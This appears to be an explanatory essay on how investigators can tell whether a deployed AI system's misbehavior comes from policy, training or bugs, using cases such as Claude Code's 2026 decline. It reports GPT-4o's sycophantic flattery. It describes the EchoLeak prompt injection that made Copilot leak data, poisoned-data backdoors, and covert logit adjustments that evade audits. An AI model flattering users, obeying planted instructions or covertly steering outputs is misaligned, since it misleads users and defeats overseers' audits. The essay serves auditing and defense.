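# Policy, learned behavior or bug: finding the cause when a deployed AI system misbehaves

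## The three causes and how a deployed AI system is put together

When an AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant misbehaves, there are three possible kinds of cause. An *intended policy* is behavior that someone with authority over the system chose, whether or not they disclosed it. *Learned behavior* is behavior that the model acquired in training and that nobody specified. A *bug* is an error in code or configuration, outside the model's training, that makes the system depart from what its builders intended. Often there is a *mixed cause*, meaning that two or more of these acted together and removing one would have prevented or changed the outcome.

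The remedy depends on the cause. A company can reverse a policy within hours. A bug needs a code fix, and preferably a test that would catch it next time. Learned behavior is harder to fix because there is no line of code to delete, so the developer has to retrain the model or work around the problem from outside. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the *system prompt* on claude.ai (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's conversation) and left the repair in training for later models. Anyone who uses the same model without that prompt presumably still gets the unrepaired behavior, so the cause also affects whether a problem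 will come back.

Blame also depends on the cause. A programmer whose coding assistant forgets what it was doing loses the same amount of time whether the company was saving money or had made a mistake in its code, but will probably feel differently about the two. In spring 2026, many customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, suspected the company of rationing scarce computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, found that the company's admission of technical errors did little to calm them.

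### One request from start to finish

A *deployed system* consists of the model and the instructions, filters, retrieval, routing and serving code that together produce what the user sees. A *component* is any part of the system that can alter the output. A single message passes through many components.

The message may first go through a router, software that picks which of several models will answer. The router can fail, as it did shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of a day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). A router can also carry out a company's decision. The following month, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive messages to a stricter model, one message at a time, without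 notifying users. From the outside, the failure and the decision both look like a sudden change in the assistant's behavior.

Next, code called scaffolding (or the harness) assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new message, and any tool results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes failures at this stage. A coding agent may fail to fix an error because the scaffolding didn't pass on all the error messages. A system prompt may also affect answers on subjects far from its own. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to direct its answer on one political topic, and Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

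Retrieval adds material from elsewhere, such as web pages, emails, a customer's order history or stored memories. Sometimes this material is missing. For example, a support agent that hits a limit on database queries will give generic advice instead of its usual specific advice. The material can also be malicious. In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The attacker's email was the trigger, but the attack also depended on a weakness in the system. Ezell and colleagues identify two possible weaknesses: the scaffolding did not filter the email, and the model may not have separated planted commands from the user's own. They could not determine from public information how much each contributed.

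The system then runs the assembled text through the model. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, turn the text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Learned behavior comes from these weights. For example, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, though nobody had asked for that. Even with all the records, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several training changes, each of which had looked good by itself, may have caused the behavior together.

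Serving software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An error at this stage can garble the output of a good model. OpenAI reported that on February 20, 2024, its system began producing nonsensical word sequences because inference kernels (the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic) returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. Anthropic also had serving bugs in August and September 2025.

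Filters check the system's inputs and outputs. On Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, automated classifiers check every request for topics such as offensive hacking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and memory, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. By default, the system then re-runs the request on another Claude model and displays a notice. A wrongly blocked biology question is hard to classify because the block is a mistake, but Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose and accepts some false alarms as a matter of policy.

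### Which component, and did anyone mean it?

Which component produced a behavior and whether anyone intended it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. An engineer can often answer the first by experiment, but the second is about people. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, so it isn't safe to classify everything in the system prompt as policy or everything in the weights as learned behavior.

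Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a policy that could have been implemented in almost any part of the system. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without showing the user any sign of it. Anthropic said it could do this by modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs), or using a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional or selected weights. Fine-tuning would put a deliberate restriction into the weights, so a researcher who traced a poor answer to the weights would probably have mistaken the policy for learned behavior.

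Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours of the release. The company apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff", and the revised system card describes a visible switch to another model instead of the original limit. Outsiders could identify that limit as policy because Anthropic had written it down on one page of a 319-page document.

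Weights also carry policy in a more ordinary way. Anthropic trains its models toward a written constitution, which states the values it wants them to act on, so much of what the weights produce is intended, alongside other effects of training. A system prompt can also contain a mistake, as Claude Code's did in April 2026, even though it looks like the most direct statement of what a developer wants.

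Published classification schemes differ in how well they separate the questions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts unintentional failures by their source and intentional harms by their target, so it cannot record which component carried out a deliberate harm. *Astra* (2026) does better, with separate fields for the stage at which a risk arose, the entity responsible, and intent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists root causes for investigators to consider: poisoned data, planted backdoors, several kinds of attack through the input, drift, a substituted model, and a model that works faithfully but still causes harm. The list omits a developer's own decision, so the closest entry for the covert Fable limit would have been the last one, which fits it badly.

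### Three levels of access

How far an investigator gets with either question depends on what they can see. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the terms, *black-box access* covers only inputs and outputs, *grey-box access* adds the deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration, and *white-box access* adds the weights and training data. Usage varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or sampling probabilities, and puts source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

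Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model has white-box access and links the behavior to poisoned training examples. The firm has grey-box access and can show that a suspect document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behavior on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured. A regulator with black-box access can demonstrate a pattern of harm but cannot tell whether the source is the model or its inputs, and by then the supplier has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the people who first notice the harm usually cannot get the longest-lasting evidence, the weights and training records, while the exact text that went into the model is usually lost after the request unless logging was already on.

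White-box access in this sense still does not establish intent, because weights hold no record of who wanted what. To establish intent, an investigator needs change logs, internal messages and test results, or an account from the people who made the change.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic gave such an account on April 23, 2026, in a *postmortem*, a written explanation of what went wrong, why, and what will change. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code had become forgetful, careless or less intelligent. The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product. The API, the underlying service that outside developers call directly, was unaffected.

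| Change | In force | Models | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default setting |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those running with the new system prompt |

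Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with far less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box inside the product. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, defended the setting as a sweet spot for most users. Not everyone had seen the dialog. One user replied that they had learned of the new default only after the quality of their output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 and later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

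The caching failure was clearly a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. Because resuming a long session is slow and expensive, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything, and the repeated clearing probably also used up users' allowances faster than it should have.

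The faulty code passed human review, automated review and several layers of tests. Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from Anthropic's own staff, including a display change that suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Willison (2026) reported the day after the postmortem that he had eleven idle sessions open on his machine, and guessed that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones. The bug was almost constant for people who work this way, but people who finished each task in one sitting would never have encountered it.

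The brevity instruction was a response to learned behavior. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Among other measures, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran *ablations* on a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time and measuring the difference. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

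That is good evidence about the component but a poor measure of what users lost, because it comes from one evaluation and one line, and Anthropic itself wrote that the line harmed quality in combination with other prompt changes. The wish for brevity was policy, and the code delivered the instruction as written, but nobody had foreseen how the trained model would respond to it. "Mixed cause" therefore fits better than "bug", though someone could fairly call the line a configuration error.

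From outside, the three changes looked like a single decline, because each affected a different group of users and people in every group complained that Claude had got worse. By Anthropic's dates, only the effort change and the caching bug were ever in force together, from March 26 to April 7, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls all three changes overlapping. No single fix brought a general recovery either. When high effort returned on April 7, the caching bug still affected people resuming old sessions until April 10, and the brevity instruction was added on April 16.

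Nolan (2026) covered the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, when none of the three changes was officially in force. Anthropic's staff also had trouble seeing the pattern. They began investigating in early March, but they could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and they could not reproduce the problems in their own use or tests.

The three changes may not fully explain the decline. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analyzed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and dated the decline to February. All three changes came later. Cherny thought a display change that hid the model's reasoning had probably distorted her analysis. But he also listed another deliberate change, made on February 9, which let the model set how long it reasoned on each turn. After reading five transcripts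 from a different user, Cherny wrote that every request had been sent at high effort, so the lowered default could not be the cause. He also wrote that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. That points to learned behavior in a mode that Anthropic had chosen to switch on. Users who turned the mode off disagreed about whether that helped, and the postmortem does not mention the mode.

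The three causes needed different fixes. Anthropic reversed the change to the default. For the bug, it shipped a code fix, promised to have more staff use the public version of the product, and gave its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the bug with that context, and Opus 4.6 did not. For system prompts, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every model for every change, and to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence.

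The postmortem also contains the sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models", which many users found hard to reconcile with the effort change. The two are compatible if the sentence is read narrowly. Anthropic had changed the product around the models, not their weights. It also wasn't trying to make the output worse; it wanted shorter waits and accepted a small loss of quality, which its own tests had shown. But subscribers use the whole deployed system, and on March 4 Anthropic knowingly made that system's default answers a little worse in exchange for speed. Someone who took the sentence as a promise about the product had reason to feel misled.

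Some readers doubted that Anthropic pruned idle sessions to reduce latency. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the aim was to save money and that latency was "a convenient excuse". The postmortem cannot settle this, because the code, the dates and the effects would be the same under either motive. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its covert limit on AI development work, which deliberately weakened answers.

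## What counts as a bug, and what outputs alone can prove

Calling something a bug requires a standard that it fails to meet. The repeated clearing of Claude Code's earlier reasoning in spring 2026 counts as a bug only because Anthropic meant the code to clear it once. If Anthropic had wanted the reasoning cleared on every turn, perhaps to save money, the same code would have implemented a policy. Philosophers of technology disagree about where such standards come from, and some hold that software, strictly speaking, hardly malfunctions at all.

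### Can software malfunction?

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) distinguishes two ways a manufactured object can go wrong. An object *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. An object *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an unwanted side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the person holding it.

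Both definitions depend on a comparison. Floridi and colleagues distinguish a type, such as a camera model or a program, from its tokens, the individual cameras or installed copies. One overheating camera misfunctions by comparison with others of the same model. If they all overheat, the model has to be compared with another design that does the same job safely, and the manufacturer has to recall the whole model.

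Some harmful side effects don't count as misfunctions. Cars with combustion engines pollute, but few people would call a polluting car broken. For Floridi and colleagues, a side effect is a misfunction only if a comparable design could avoid it without extraordinary effort. As clean cars become common at similar prices, pollution may come to count as one. By this test, Claude Code's lower default effort is a borderline case. Anthropic could have avoided the small loss of quality by leaving the setting at high, but users would have waited longer. Anthropic and its customers disagreed about whether the shorter wait justified the loss.

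Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so one copy cannot do worse than the others unless the hardware fails. If a programmer wants to multiply x by y but accidentally writes x + y, every copy will correctly add the two numbers. Under these definitions, Floridi and colleagues conclude that the copies do not malfunction, because they do exactly what the code specifies, and that the mistake is the programmer's. Software as a type cannot dysfunction either, in their view, since its failures always reduce to errors in design or specification. It can only misfunction, and only in a loose sense. For example, a version of Microsoft Word that restarted whenever someone typed and indented text in a certain order would misfunction by comparison with a word processor that met the same requirements without restarting.

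Floridi and colleagues give the real example of an upgrade to the online game EVE Online that stopped some players' computers from starting. Thorsteinsson, who directed the game's software group, published the faulty lines in *About the boot.ini issue* (2007). The game and Windows each had a file called boot.ini, and Windows needed its own to start. The installer script had a command to delete "boot.ini" without a full path. The developers assumed that the installer would look in the game's folder, but it looked in the root of the drive and deleted the Windows file. Floridi and colleagues trace this to a design error that every copy shared. There was no normal copy to compare with, so on their account no individual copy misfunctioned.

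de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument rests on two false assumptions. One is that software is self-contained, and the other is that the engineer has complete control over a machine's behavior through it. In practice, software is too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, and many people and other programs take part in creating and running it. A program can therefore perform badly on some occasions even though no hardware failed and nobody made a design error.

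The EVE Online case gives them some support. Windows could recover from the deletion if it was installed on the first partition of the boot drive. Most of the company's computers seem to have been set up that way, which helps explain why its testers missed the fault. So the same installer disabled one machine and left another apparently unharmed. Thorsteinsson also wondered why Windows did not protect its own startup file, but declined to blame Microsoft. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, object that de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the Windows engineers, and so only move the responsibility from one set of programmers to another. But they agree that the two assumptions fail, although Primiero co-wrote the 2015 article.

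For AI products, de Haas and Houkes seem to have the stronger argument. When ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024, the cause was low-level software that gave wrong results only on certain configurations of graphics chips, so the same model did worse in some places than in others. Floridi and colleagues could answer, as they do for a faulty compiler, that this was a design error in a different piece of software. That answer saves their thesis, but an investigator still has to work out which piece failed and whether anyone could have known. In *Can't software malfunction?*, a short summary of the article, de Haas (2025) wrote that such questions generally have no single, clear answer.

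The example of x + y remains useful, though. Nobody could discover the mistake by watching the program run, because it adds perfectly well. They would have to find out that the programmer wanted multiplication. (Courts apply their own tests of whether a product is defective.)

### A trained model and its published specification

Nobody writes down what a trained model should do with each input. In ordinary software, people decide on a function and then write code to carry it out. A model's function instead emerges when a training program runs on examples. Buda and colleagues conclude that the model has no functional specification of its own. They propose judging the training data, the training program and the resulting model together, and they sort errors into three kinds.

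- Design errors occur in the data or the training program. Someone may forget to set the batch size, for instance (the number of examples the program processes at once), so that an unsuitable default applies.
- Prediction errors are wrong outputs. Some are inevitable, because the model only approximates the function its developers wanted, and because real data contain noise that no model can predict.
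- Justification errors are right outputs for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, a classifier seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to look at the background, because the wolves in its training photographs often stood in snow.

A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a bug, since even a model trained exactly as planned will give some wrong answers. The wolf classifier shows that a faulty model can also give a run of right ones. Design errors are hard to classify. A mistake in the training program is a programming error in the usual sense, but users encounter its effects as learned behavior, and correcting the program does not repair a model that has already been trained.

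Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, raises a more radical doubt, adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke. All the sums a person has ever done fit the rule of addition, but they also fit another rule that gives the same answers so far and a different answer to some sum the person has not yet tried. Manganini argues that existing theories likewise cannot determine which function a machine implements, and proposes defining correctness by the requirements that the system's various users converge on. This may suit questions of fairness, Manganini's main subject. It is less helpful when users and the developer want different things, and finding out whether the developer chose a behavior requires evidence about the developer.

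A developer can supply part of the missing standard by publishing how its models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one purpose of publishing the spec is to let people work out whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". The spec contains hard rules that users and developers cannot override, defaults that they can, and worked examples. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI classes a reply that first demands an ethical justification as a violation. Without the spec, a user who got that reply would have to guess whether OpenAI intended it.

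OpenAI uses "bug" more broadly than an investigator should. When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the spec, OpenAI treats this as "a serious bug" and changes either the behavior or the spec so that they match. If it changes the spec, a learned behavior becomes policy even though the outputs stay the same. An investigator therefore needs the version of the spec that was in force on the day of the incident.

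The spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, such as memory, monitoring and enforcement, and it leaves out some of OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so a conflict between the model's behavior and the spec may only mean that training hasn't caught up.

Conflicts between a model's behavior and its spec are common. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases arise. Part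 of the improvement also reflects changes to the spec since OpenAI trained the older models. Even so, conflicts are common enough that a single one does little to identify the cause, which may be imperfect training, a serving fault or an undisclosed instruction. Behavior that matches a written rule is more informative, because the rule is direct evidence that someone wanted it.

### Why outputs cannot identify the component

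It is easy to be too confident about what caused an odd output. Buda and colleagues ran 64 tests of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator between August 2024 and May 2025. The prompts "A person holding a spoon" and "A person holding a fork" produced realistic pictures of people, but "A person holding a knife" produced cartoon characters, one of them a tomato, holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt produced realistic pictures again, with knives. Buda and colleagues confidently attribute the cartoons to automatic measures against violent or biased images. They are probably right, but they saw only prompts and pictures. A filter, a hidden rewriting of the prompt, or the image model's own training could each have had this effect.

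*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is general. A language model scores every possible next token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Before that step, the serving software can add its own numbers to the scores. The weights stay the same, and nothing appears in the prompt for a user to extract.

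Let P be the next-token probabilities that the model's own scores would give, and let Q be any other probabilities that someone might want users to receive. Camargo requires only that every token with a positive probability under Q also has one under P. Serving software can then turn P into Q exactly by adding log(Q/P) to each token's score.

Adding a number to a token's score multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, before any rescaling. Adding log(Q/P) therefore multiplies P by Q/P, which gives Q. Q already sums to 1, so no rescaling is necessary. Suppose a second system has different weights that produce Q directly, and its serving software adds nothing. Both systems produce Q, so nobody who sees only the outputs can tell which one they are using.

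The condition on P is easy to meet because an exponential is never zero, so a model gives every token at least a tiny probability. If Q gives a token zero probability, the number to add is minus infinity, which bans the token.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to recommend either product A or product B, and one token determines the answer. The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

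| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability, P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability the user receives, Q | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ratio, Q/P | 0.571 | 2 |
| Number added to the score, log(Q/P) | −0.560 | 0.693 |
| Check: P × (Q/P) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Two systems can each recommend B over A about 60% of the time for different reasons. In one, the weights favor A but the serving software makes B more likely, while in the other, the weights favor B and the serving software changes nothing. An auditor who sent a million requests could estimate that rate very precisely but could not tell which system produced it. The same holds for long answers, because the serving software can calculate a new adjustment for each token from the text so far.

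The auditor could still detect a change. If B used to come up 30 times in 100 and now comes up 60 times, chance is a very poor explanation. One standard measure of the change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.3. But as Camargo points out, detecting a shift is different from finding its cause. The developer may have changed the model, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the sampling settings or the scores.

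Camargo worries most about what the article calls Probability Placement, in which a company quietly makes a sponsor's product more likely to appear in an assistant's answers. The answers would contain no visible advertisement, and rival products would still come up sometimes. Camargo gives no evidence that any major provider does this, but some watermarking systems already use similar machinery. They mark AI-written text by nudging the choice of tokens, and developers have built them for large-scale use. OpenAI promises in its Model Spec not to optimize answers for revenue. If ChatGPT favored one brand, its outputs alone could not show whether OpenAI had broken that promise.

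The proof is about which component produces the behavior, not whether anyone intended it. If the serving software promotes product B, the reason may be a paid placement, which is policy, or a test setting that someone forgot to remove, which is a bug. If the weights favor B, the developer may have fine-tuned them to do so, or the training text may have praised B more often.

The proof also doesn't make the two systems equally plausible. To reproduce another model's behavior on every subject, the serving software would need that model's probabilities in every context, which is close to running the second model alongside the first. Few companies would go to that trouble. Slightly shifting the output on one brand or one political topic takes much less work, so the ambiguity matters most for narrow biases.

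### What breaks the tie

Camargo assumes an auditor who has only outputs, but several kinds of further evidence can separate the two systems. One is a reference run, in which the auditor runs a known copy of the model with known settings. If the copy recommends B 30 times in 100 and the public service does so 60 times, those weights alone do not explain the difference. The auditor must be sure, though, that the service uses the same weights and the same prompt and retrieved text, if any. Token probabilities help mainly alongside such a run, because the service may report them after the adjustment, in which case both systems report 0.4 and 0.6.

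Logs can provide more direct evidence, because they may record the prompt, the retrieved documents, the router's choice and the settings for a particular request. Response times can also help, because extra processing may slow a response measurably, although Camargo rates the usual delay from adjusting scores as only low to moderate. The date of a change can help too, because unchanged weights cannot by themselves explain behavior that changed overnight.

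Attestation is a more ambitious remedy. In Camargo's version, protected hardware signs a record of what ran and when. The record contains hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the weights, the adjustment policy, the sampling settings and the serving code. An auditor can then check that the declared system is the one that ran. The signature would be valid even if the declared system contained a bug or an objectionable policy, so someone still has to examine the system's contents. An auditor with privileged access can do that, and can also switch off the adjustment to see whether the preference for B disappears.

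Most investigators can get only some of this evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun organize their process model for AI forensics around this limit. They divide an investigation into four phases and set out what each level of access allows.

| Phase | White-box access | Grey-box access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and records, as well as logs | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool records, settings | Inputs, outputs and timing |
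| Preservation | Hash and sign weights and data; save checkpoints | Copy the retrieval store, logs and settings before they change | Keep dated transcripts and the reported version |
| Analysis | Trace behavior to training examples; compare weights with a sound copy; inspect internal activity | Match logs to events; replay inputs through the parts within reach | Probe behavior; build a substitute model |
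| Reporting | Causal account that others can reproduce | Partial reconstruction with a probable cause | Behavioral findings with low confidence |

They advise investigators to first collect whatever will disappear soonest among the evidence they can reach. Their ranking starts with the chips' memory, which the next request may overwrite, followed by the assembled input, network traffic and the server's working memory. Logs come next, then the retrieval store and the agent's own records, and finally the weights and training data, which last longest.

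The black-box column has the most gaps. A provider may update a model without notice, so the system under examination may no longer be the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, dated link between a behavior and the exact model version, settings and retrieved material behind it. A substitute model that an investigator trains to imitate the original's outputs can at best reproduce Q, and Camargo's proof applies to it too. Studying the substitute's weights won't reveal whether the original system got Q from its own weights or from its serving software.

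The process model is better suited to attacks than to a company's own decisions and mistakes. Its list of root causes centers on attacks and has no entry for the provider's own policy or for an ordinary serving bug. An investigator using the list would probably have to file Claude Code's caching bug under the entry for a model that works faithfully but still causes harm, which would describe the model accurately but miss the faulty code around it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present the workflow as a first scaffold and have not yet evaluated it on a body of real investigations.

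### How evidence shifts the odds

An investigator who cannot tell which cause is responsible can still judge which is more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cause given the evidence is its probability before seeing the evidence (the prior) times the probability of seeing that evidence if that cause were responsible (the likelihood), divided by the sum of these products across all the causes.

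In a hypothetical case, a chatbot suddenly starts giving slanted answers on one political topic, behaves normally on everything else, and returns to normal within hours.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Learned behavior | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Bug | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Policy began as the least likely of the three and ends up at about 71%. The likelihoods reflect how each cause usually operates. Learned behavior is stored in the weights, and companies seldom replace those for just one afternoon. Most bugs have nothing to do with politics. Editing an instruction and then removing it after complaints would quite easily produce this pattern. Only the ratio between the likelihoods matters, so 0.05 for policy and 0.005 for the other two would give the same result.

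This is consistent with Camargo. The two systems in the proof produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of samples can shift the odds between them. But policies, bugs and learned behavior tend to differ in when they start, what they affect and how long they last, and those differences are evidence of which one is the cause.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose an engineer points out that the company's topic filters often break in just this way after an update, and the investigator raises the likelihood for a bug from 0.05 to 0.25. Policy and bug then each have a probability of about 45%, and learned behavior has 9%. Ten thousand screenshots of the same incident don't count as ten thousand separate pieces of evidence, because people will post screenshots of the fault whatever caused it.

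The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three causes is at work. A mix of causes would need its own row, and so would an employee's unauthorized change to the system prompt, which is neither a policy nor an ordinary mistake. People's biases in judging intent can also distort the numbers, especially the priors.

If the company denies that anyone ordered the slanted answers, and would do so whichever cause was real, the likelihood is the same in every row and the posteriors stay at 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. A denial changes the posteriors if it would be harder to issue when false. Suppose the company publishes its complete change log for the day, and the investigator thinks it would do so with probability 0.1 if the cause were policy and 0.5 if it were either of the others. Each of the three causes then has a posterior of one third.

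## How people judge whether a failure was intended

Bayes' rule needs priors and likelihoods, which usually come from somebody's judgment. Research in attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behavior, shows some of the ways such judgments go wrong.

In 1967, the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when it occurs and absent when it doesn't. In this *covariation model*, an observer asks whether other people see the same effect (consensus), whether it is specific to one object (distinctiveness), and whether it recurs (consistency).

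Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a miners' strike, and the answer strongly favors the mining company. If other users get balanced answers, the cause is probably specific to this user, perhaps a stored memory or a leading question. If the chatbot slants its answers on every subject, an instruction about this strike is an unlikely cause. If the slant disappears when the user asks again, it may have come from random token sampling or a temporary fault.

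If all users get slanted answers every time they ask about the strike, but not when they ask about other topics, the model suggests that the cause is how the chatbot handles the strike. It doesn't identify the component responsible or show whether anyone intended the slant.

Consensus is hard to judge from social media, because people with a problem post about it more than people without one. Replies can also make a problem seem less real than it is. Users unaffected by Claude Code's caching bug, for example, could truthfully reply to the complaints that they had seen nothing wrong.

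### What people call intentional

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people what it means to do something intentionally. Participants mentioned a desire for the outcome, a belief that the act would lead to it, an intention to perform the act, and awareness of performing it. When they judged actual cases, they also required skill. Participants agreed closely about which behaviors were intentional, whether or not the researchers gave them a definition. Chandrashekar reports two replications of that result, with 46 and 817 participants, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*.

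The Psychologist illustrates the skill requirement with Jake, a poor shot who aims at a bullseye and hits it by luck. In a study by Knobe, 72% of participants said that Jake did not hit it intentionally. AI developers are sometimes in Jake's position, because they can't fully control what a model learns. A developer who wants a warmer model might try a training change with little idea of what it will do, and get the warmer model by luck.

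Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found that people often call a harm intentional when a company foresaw it but didn't want it, so they don't always require desire. Knobe randomly gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead, and the environment suffers. The other story is almost identical, except that the program helps the environment.

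In the harm story, 82% of participants said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but in the help story only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill, the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help. Psychologists call this asymmetry in judgments of intention the *side-effect effect*. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

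A company that foresaw a harm and shipped anyway is in roughly the chairman's position, and most people will probably say it caused the harm on purpose. They may be right to blame the company, but "on purpose" covers both wanting the harm and merely accepting it. An investigator should distinguish the two because they leave different evidence. A company that wanted the harm may have worked toward it, while one that accepted it may have left only a test result and a decision to release.

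Real companies are also rarely as certain as the chairman, and they rarely say that they don't care. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but those doubts were much weaker than the vice-president's flat prediction. One way to check for the bias is to imagine that the same decision, made with the same knowledge, had helped users. Someone who would call that result a lucky accident should hesitate to call the harm deliberate.

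Researchers disagree about why the asymmetry occurs. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted that people talk this way, as Knobe notes in a reply to them, but suspected that people use the word "intentionally" partly to express blame. Anger did not account for the judgments in the three studies of *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, though people who held the character more responsible also tended to see more intention. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, object that Knobe interpreted the results through an abstract summary that differs significantly from the stories participants read. The objection matters for AI companies because participants read that the chairman brushed aside a warning, which may have influenced them as much as his foresight did.

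Asking a chatbot for a neutral opinion may not help. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, every language model tested rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. Models with only their initial training showed little sign of this effect.

### Two opposite rules of thumb

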